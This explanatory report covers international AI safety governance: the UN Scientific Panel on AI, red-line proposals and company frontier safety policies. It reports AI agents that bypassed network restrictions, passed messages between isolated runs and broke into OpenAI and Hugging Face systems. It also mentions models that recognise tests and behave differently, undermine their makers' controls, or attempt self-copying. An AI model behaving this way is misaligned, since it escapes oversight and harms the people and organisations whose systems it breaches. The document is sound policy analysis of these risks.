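Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly would normally have appointed them without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the panel and the annual political meeting attached to it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will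 determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, but its supporters hope that shared findings will lead to shared rules, so a government that does not want those rules has reason to object to the panel itself.

Others had narrower concerns. Ukraine's representative said the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but asked its members to agree on a procedure for using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish it.

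The panel's members, two of them American and two Chinese, first met in March. Guterres told them to set their own working methods and priorities and to deliver an assessment within a few months, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Its co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the other AI assessment, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July.

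The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. Leading developers had begun to hold back models that crossed certain risk thresholds, but they had set the thresholds themselves, and nobody outside the companies checked them. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that few include any measure of whether they work. It also listed questions it could not answer, such as whether gains on particular tasks will raise productivity across an economy.

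Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Panel's political counterpart. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

In the meantime, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue thematic briefs, and on 21 September 2026 it published one on an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. In the Panel's press release,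 *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

### Broad consensus and the evidence dilemma

The Panel settles its text by "broad consensus". According to the disclaimer in the preliminary report, members broadly agree with the findings but need not endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described a stricter test, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all the members agreed (United Nations transcript, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*). Under her test, a single member could block a finding that the disclaimer would allow despite a few objections. In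 *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the Panel to say what level of agreement it requires and what happens to minority views.

Both AI assessments describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government needs evidence to choose a sensible rule, but evidence about AI often arrives after the rule would have been most useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that a government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

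Bengio told reporters at the launch that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes a year or two, and that the technology has moved on by the time the study appears. The studies the UN Panel found also disagreed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

Safety testing has further problems. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test during training. The best models now score almost perfectly on many tests, so their scores cannot show which of them is more capable. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a reassuring result may be wrong. The Panel described several partial remedies: tests in which a model carries out realistic tasks, methods for examining what happens inside a model,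 and monitoring after release, including incident reports. Most of these require money, or access to models that outsiders seldom get.

An assessment panel only summarises research that others have done, so it cannot shorten the delay. But it can help officials distinguish questions that research has not settled from those they are unsure about only because they have not read the literature. Bengio suggested that governments look for decisions that would still be sound whether AI progress stalls next month or accelerates.

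### How a report without recommendations can shape norms

Bengio told reporters that leaving recommendations out helps keep preferences from distorting the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Even without recommendations, though, a description can change what people expect of a developer.

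A scientific panel can shape norms by defining terms. The first International AI Safety Report recorded wide agreement that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. Experts still disagree about how large that risk is, as Bommasani notes. If biologists at Larkspur, the invented company, say that a library gives the same help as their model, they are making a claim about marginal risk, which Larkspur's trial would measure. The UN Panel's September brief likewise defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Negotiators can cite that definition if they use the phrase in a draft treaty.

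A panel can also list what careful organisations do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. Qinghua Lu, who contributed to the brief, mentioned incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and warned that these may not be enough for more capable agents. Such a list is not binding, but once it exists, a developer that reports no incidents may have to explain why, much as the United States felt it had to explain its land mines in Korea.

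In practice, the Panel's descriptions sometimes come close to recommendations. The preliminary report compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine, and concludes that without something similar the assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. This clearly implies that AI should be independently assessed too. Elsewhere the Panel called regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and described a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option" for it. That is close to advice, and it favours the UN, which created the Panel.

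Third, panels can influence how regulators apply laws that refer to good practice without defining it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art". If a panel reported that specialists regard a particular method as standard, a regulator could ask a company why it had not used that method, without any change to the law.

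For some methods, there is not yet a consensus for a panel to record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines attempts to estimate how likely and how severe the harms from an AI system would be. Engineers make such estimates for nuclear reactors by breaking an accident into smaller failures and assigning each a probability, which works if they can list the failures in advance. Nobody can yet list the possible failures of a general-purpose model. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what it should mean. A company can therefore choose a weak method and describe it as current practice.

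Even when a panel states a baseline, its wording can be too cautious to settle an argument. On biological weapons, the UN Panel wrote that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Larkspur's critics could quote the point about expertise, while Larkspur's biologists could quote the point about uncertainty.

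### Citations and changed decisions

A citation shows at most that someone read a report. Better evidence that the report changed a decision would be a change in behaviour whose timing or form only the report can explain, as with the journal editors' deadline in 2005. Most of the known uses of the two AI assessments do not provide such evidence.

The two bodies have influenced each other. The UN Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its point about developers' goodwill and its finding that governance instruments are fragmented. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and gave the UN Panel's broader remit as one of the reasons. The remit therefore helped change a decision, though one that experts made about their own work.

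The reports have been more visible than influential at summits. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park, and its first edition was ready for the Paris summit of February 2025. There the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In Geneva, governments discussed the UN Panel's findings under four headings: opportunities, divides between countries, safety and human rights. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that coordinated the preparations for the meeting, reports considerable agreement that safeguards were inadequate but mentions no specific commitment by any government. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued in September that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed, in which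 case governments do not need another assessment.

On the day the September brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the initiative. The wording is close to the Panel's concerns, but the brief can hardly have prompted a declaration adopted within hours of its release, unless the negotiators had seen it early. They could have read the July report or the news about OpenAI's agents.

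Guterres has made more direct use of the Panel. He endorsed the brief the same day, and at a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, which has not yet been written. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Incident reporting was one of the practices Lu had highlighted in September. As early as July, however, Guterres had told governments not to wait, so the Panel probably gave him better arguments for a position he already held.

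Scientific panels have learned from company safety policies at least as much as they have informed them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025. These policies are protocols for testing models for severe risks and adding safeguards as the models grow more capable. Their report also said that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies acted before the report described the practice. The report may then spread it to companies that have not yet adopted it, but a match between a company's policy and a panel's list of practices does not show which came first.

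Neither body had any obvious influence on the most forceful government action of the period. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and Tucker and colleagues write that the executive imposed and ended it at its own discretion, not through any process set out in statute. The suspension ended the night before the UN Panel launched its report. At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, and both co-chairs answered that making recommendations was not their job.

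The IPCC has had longer to show results. Bommasani ties its six assessments closely to international agreements, including the Paris Agreement and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries. But another reporter at the launch told the co-chairs that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and that "it didn't work". Agreements did follow the reports, but that doesn't show whether governments would have signed weaker agreements, or none, without the reports.

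### Whether consensus understates the danger

Critics of the IPCC have long argued that seeking consensus favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities, which policymakers also need to know about. Bommasani adds that AI experts disagree most about those extreme risks. If the Panel's report gives a lower bound on the risk, a minister who reads it as a best estimate will underestimate the danger.

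Ressa responded at the launch that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the agreed minimum was alarming enough. Panels can also report a possible catastrophe without claiming that everyone expects it. The IPCC can describe alternative interpretations. Bengio and colleagues added scenarios and forecasts to their second edition, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

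The September brief was less restrained than the July report. It did not estimate the chance of a severe loss of control or treat that uncertainty as reassuring. But the press release said, based on one incident and wider research, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also acknowledged that the default interpretation was a failure of basic cybersecurity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

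Tucker and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry. They ask why the preliminary report devotes so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems produce. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt those members' integrity, but readers cannot tell whether a topic is emphasized because the evidence warrants it or because of who took part. The Panel could answer both criticisms by publishing how it chose its topics and setting out competing views where its members disagreed.

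### Who can steer the content

Governments can influence an IPCC summary openly, in a meeting where the scientists hold a veto, but any influence on the UN Panel would be harder to see. The Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and its members have full discretion over the text. But Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, paid for the work, and the report names them without giving amounts or conditions. Member states wanted the UN's role to be administrative and logistical, and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, and the secretariat's duties include "other substantive support" if the Panel asks for it. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the scientists and an office with its own policies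 to promote.

The International AI Safety Report depends particularly on the British government. The UK AI Security Institute supplies much of its secretariat, the British state owns the copyright, and a British minister wrote one of the forewords. The safeguard against undue influence is the writers' discretion over the content, backed by the chair's reputation.

Companies can also influence these panels. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, and Oweke notes that some of these firms have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Four members could not outvote the rest, but a body that works by consensus gives more influence to anyone willing to hold out. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the draft of the International AI Safety Report.

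The case for letting them in is that much of the relevant knowledge is inside companies, which produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 by the Panel's own figures. Excluding company researchers would not remove the dependence in any case, because the Panel relies on evidence that developers produce, such as benchmark scores, while warning that developers assess themselves. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They ask for published declarations of interest and a standing committee that can make members step aside. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. (One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and disclosed it.)

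### Speed and duplication

The preliminary report's figures ran to May 2026, which Ressa said at the launch on 1 July already felt like a while ago. One of the report's main examples was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be very hard for AI. The best score on the test had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. At that rate of progress, an annual report is out of date for part of every year.

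The finding that companies design their own safety tests will stay true until that arrangement changes, but a benchmark score may be out of date within a few weeks. The Panel can also publish briefs on urgent matters, and its brief on OpenAI's agents came out about two months after the events ended. To publish that quickly, the Panel issued an "advance unedited version", with corrections to follow.

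Duplication is a more awkward problem, because the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel share people as well as subjects. Bengio leads both, and UN Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the report. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. Officials in small ministries also have to read both assessments, and the EU has its own scientific panel too.

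The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report serve somewhat different needs. Because the General Assembly appointed it, the panel can claim to speak to every government, including those of the 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The report can examine a narrower set of risks in more depth. If either loses funding or political support, the other can continue.

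The US government backs neither the UN Panel nor the second International AI Safety Report, though American researchers work on both. It voted against the Panel and is not listed among the governments that nominated advisers to the Report, although China is. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and it is what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state, one whose support a norm needs to succeed. If the US government does not accept the evidence as a starting point, it will be hard to establish that evidence as the baseline for American companies.

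### The proposal to use a research conference

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks both kinds of panel leave a gap. Researchers generate evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but he argued before the UN Panel formed that nobody had the task of helping AI scientists resolve their disagreements. He proposed giving this task to NeurIPS, the largest and best-known AI research conference, which over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He argued that scientists already respect NeurIPS and that anyone in the field can take part, whereas politicians control the summits.

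He suggested three inexpensive trials: a standing working group that meets year-round, a special track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of participants' opinions before and after. He chose two technical questions that are delaying policy as the first topics. One is which evaluations are sound enough to count as state of the art. The other is how to decide which models a rule should cover, since researchers disagree about whether training compute is a good enough proxy for risk.

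Bommasani expected colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replied that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has widened its scope many times. He responded to the concern that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists had also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with opposed views of the future can still agree on better ways to measure.

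His proposal has two weaknesses. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and many of its participants work there. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this, but researchers who help define the tests their employer must pass have a much larger conflict than those asked to review a rival's paper. The conference also gives governments no role, so they would have less reason to feel bound by its conclusions than by an IPCC summary they had approved. The conference seems better suited to narrow technical questions, such as how to define state-of-the-art risk modelling, for which Jackson and colleagues could not find a definition. A survey would cost little and would show how many researchers hold each view, which the UN Panel's "broad consensus" does not.

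## Expert meetings that propose limits on AI

Since 2023, groups of experts have met to propose things AI systems should never do, usually called red lines. The UN Panel's co-chairs, by contrast, would not tell governments what to do. The best-known lists come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition that asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Scientists who meet in Singapore have set out the research that such limits would need. Governments have not reached the agreement the petition asked for, and there is little evidence that the lists have changed what any company does.

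### What a red line has to specify

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A prohibition on use restricts people, for example by forbidding an army to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, while a prohibition on behaviour restricts the system itself. To be enforceable, either kind needs a named use or behaviour, a test for it, and a response agreed in advance, but the published lists mostly just name the use or behaviour.

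Self-copying appears on both lists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that could copy or improve itself unless people had explicitly approved this and helped with it. The Call's example would forbid companies to develop or deploy systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Both wordings concern what a system can do, so a model that has never copied itself could still breach them. But a model that can copy itself with an engineer's approval can probably also do so without it, so it is unclear what difference the approval makes.

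Before an inspector could check Larkspur, the invented company, someone would have to settle at least these points. The answers are made up to show the level of detail needed.

| Question | A checkable answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as a copy? | The whole model, running on a computer that Larkspur does not control |
| What counts as approval? | A named employee's written permission for that copy; a general order to keep a service running is not enough |
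| What does the model start with? | Its usual tools, a simulated internet, $500 and 48 hours |
| Which version do testers use? | The one intended for release, and another without its trained refusals |
| How many successes breach the line? | One in 100 attempts |
| Who runs the test? | An outside evaluator, before release and after each major update |
| What happens after a breach? | Larkspur stops all use of the model and tells the regulator within a day; only the regulator can let it resume |

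*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to measure self-copying and resistance to shutdown in AI models, but only under particular conditions of software, environment, task and budget. Changing any of these conditions could change the result. A model that fails with $500 might succeed with $5,000. The response to a model crossing a threshold also has to be decided beforehand, preferably by someone other than the developer. Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold.

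Even a well-specified test cannot prove that a model is unable to copy itself. One successful copy proves the ability, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability or that the model recognised the test. Scholefield and colleagues record that the UK AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The IDAIS signatories nevertheless put the burden of proof on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. No developer can currently do that with high confidence for a general-purpose model. A regulator who applied the statement strictly would therefore have to halt frontier development, and a more lenient one would have to decide what weaker evidence to accept.

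### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai each produced a joint statement signed by between 24 and 32 people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, signed all three. Executives of the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, but nobody from a leading American developer did. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

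The Beijing statement of March 2024 contains the red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
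- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

For enforcement, the signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit found its regulation good enough. Restricting market access would be a strong way to enforce the rules, comparable to the research grants that were used to enforce the Asilomar proposals, but governments would have to set up the system. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

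In Venice that September, the scientists called for agreements between states on preparing for AI emergencies and for research into ways of verifying safety claims. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those proposed in Beijing, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. Signatories of its statement said that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls. They asked for "verifiable" red lines and an international body to coordinate standards and checks, according to IDAIS's summary.

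A year later, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably crossed the limit on cyberattacks proposed in Beijing, because no person directed the individual steps. But the Beijing signatories had not said how large a loss must be to count as serious, and nobody had the authority to decide whether the harm was equivalent to a serious loss.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government chose a less contentious subject, the research that would make AI safer. For the first version of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight experts compiled a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, and sent it to everyone attending a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, and the writers revised the text several times after written and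 in-person comments. They left out policy. They argued that some safety research gives nobody much of a competitive edge, so rivals can share it, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

A second conference in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The updated document sorts research into four categories:

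- Risk assessment covers ways of measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- Control covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when necessary.
- Societal resilience covers preparing for the misuse and failures that get past the other safeguards. It was part of control in 2025, and the writers made it a separate category because incidents had increased.

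The Consensus only partly fits the definition of an independent body's work. A Singaporean government agency supplies much of the secretariat and has a seat on the steering committee. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, also has a seat on the committee.

Tegmark and colleagues listed technical red lines as a subject for future work. More than two years after the Beijing statement, Casper and Mindermann still list "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority. Several scientists who signed the statement in Beijing sat on the steering committee, so the people who proposed the red lines evidently regard them as unfinished.

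### The Global Call and its deadline

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them operating "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its organisers give examples, such as autonomous weapons and systems that nobody can switch off, but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

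With less than four weeks to go, governments have no such agreement. The organisers had hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a document defining clear red lines. The co-chairs' summary instead focused on global divides, capacity, human rights, child protection and cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Governments' priorities may be one reason. In the consultations beforehand, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

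The closest thing to an answer is the declaration that Finland and Norway led in September. Its 22 signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and bring governments together when an AI system crosses defined capability thresholds. The declaration sets no thresholds and is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

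The American position makes further international action unlikely. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The UN secretary-general's latest request is for a framework on AI risks within a year, with a deadline of November 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

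Agreeing on even one limit on AI can take many years. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 14 years, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists told reporters that Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

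### Traces of influence

Most claims that these statements have influenced governments come from the people who organised them. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that, after the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI, whose founder signed the statement, published that account. It does not show that the officials did anything afterwards.

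The Global Call's organisers say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries. They also say the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each of their six workshops, but the agreement was hardly independent, because they convened all six workshops themselves and their own examples cover much the same areas. In their review of progress since the launch, they include Pope Francis among the political leaders who support binding limits, although he died five months before the launch.

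Shared wording is better evidence, but it is easy to read too much into it. In May 2024 Brian Tse, head of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, told the AI summit in Seoul that the world urgently needed red lines for risks "that may be intolerable to the international community". At the same summit, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The speech is unlikely to have led to a pledge made at the same summit, so both probably drew on the same discussions. The Call's organisers also find red lines in the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies published their first versions in 2023, before the Beijing statement.

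In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also used the phrase "red lines", calling on governments to agree on them and set up independent verification (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). The same month, China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI from "getting out of control", a concern the IDAIS scientists share. Its remarks came as Chinese authorities released a new version of the national safety framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) connects the remarks to recent warnings from the American AI industry and does not mention the IDAIS meetings.

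The participants' clearest route to influence is through their other jobs. When they signed, Kwok-Yan Lam ran Singapore's AI safety institute, Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the committee that writes European AI standards, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the UN's advisory body. Zeng and another signatory, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, later led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a UN-centred system and was published by the World Internet Conference, a China-backed organisation. In Haas's theory, experts gain lasting influence by taking posts like these. The posts are evidence that the signatories have access to officials, but not that the signatories caused any government to change a rule.

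### Vague lines and cheap signatures

The organisers can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that diplomats often settle a principle before the details. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Inspections would suit a limit on large training runs better than a ban on self-copying, which inspectors could check only by testing the model.

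The signatories are also self-selected. The Call's organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission. Nobody knows how many others disagree. The groups also overlap heavily. Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed both the Call and at least one IDAIS statement. The documents are therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think, but they do show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text.

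Signing may also require no change from a company. Pachocki could sign the Call without OpenAI changing its plans, and two years after the Beijing scientists asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety, Casper and Mindermann found that investment in AI capabilities still outpaced safety work. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. Anthropic had chosen those limits itself, but the letter suggests that published limits can become harder to abandon because a company's own staff can press it to keep them.

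### A channel between rivals

The meetings may be useful even if governments never adopt the lists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that rival states may each refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust the other to do the same, but that extreme shared risks have led rivals to arms control agreements before. Scientists can work on the tests and verification methods before their governments are ready to negotiate. They also have recent failures in common. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot all acted outside the intended limits of tests during 2026.

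Official talks have also resumed. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a new round on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that such talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. By October, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents. In 2024, before the Call, they had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, which is one of the Call's examples.

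No public evidence connects either agreement to the scientists' dialogues. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, but mentions none with the American government, which most firmly opposes global rules.

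## Company safety policies that began as an evaluator's proposal

Frontier safety policies, the safety protocols that companies publish for their own models, are the best-documented case of AI developers adopting an outside expert proposal. The testing organisation METR developed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that September, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. Most of METR's structure remains. Its most demanding term was that developers should stop building more capable models if their protections fell behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since loosened their requirements to take account of what rivals do.

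### The 2023 proposal

METR started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name when it became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Three months earlier, it had proposed responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would stop deploying its models, or stop making them more capable, until the protections improved.

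METR illustrated this with a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to prevent users from getting that help, by monitoring use, restricting it or training the model to refuse. It would also need to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to avoid building more models with that ability until its security improved.

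Another example, from METR's own research, was a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles, which METR called autonomous replication and adaptation. METR thought a policy might require an indefinite pause for still more dangerous abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction.

In METR's view, a good policy had five components: limits on capability, the protections needed at each limit, evaluations that give early warning, a response that includes being ready to pause, and accountability to people who can check and criticise the company. METR wrote sample language for each.

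METR meant its proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities. The proposal therefore depended on the tests, and METR warned that it might be impossible to build tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, it edited the page because readers worried that it was offering company policies as a substitute for regulation. It hoped the policies would instead give regulators tested practices to start from.

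METR included an exception from the beginning, because the policies could make matters worse if cautious developers stopped while careless ones carried on. A developer could keep going if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

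### How a policy works

A developer starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI could lead to a catastrophe. For Larkspur, the invented company, this might be a novice growing a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. Larkspur then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that threat becomes realistic, and schedules tests to check whether its models are close to it. If a model reaches the threshold, Larkspur adds safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. If it can't add them in time, it delays the release or stops training.

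METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve published policies part by part.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that draw out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often it tests | 9 |
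| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse by customers | 12 |
| Weight security | Measures against theft of the model | 11 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Accountability | Who oversees compliance, inside and outside | 12 |
| Updates | How it revises the policy | 12 |

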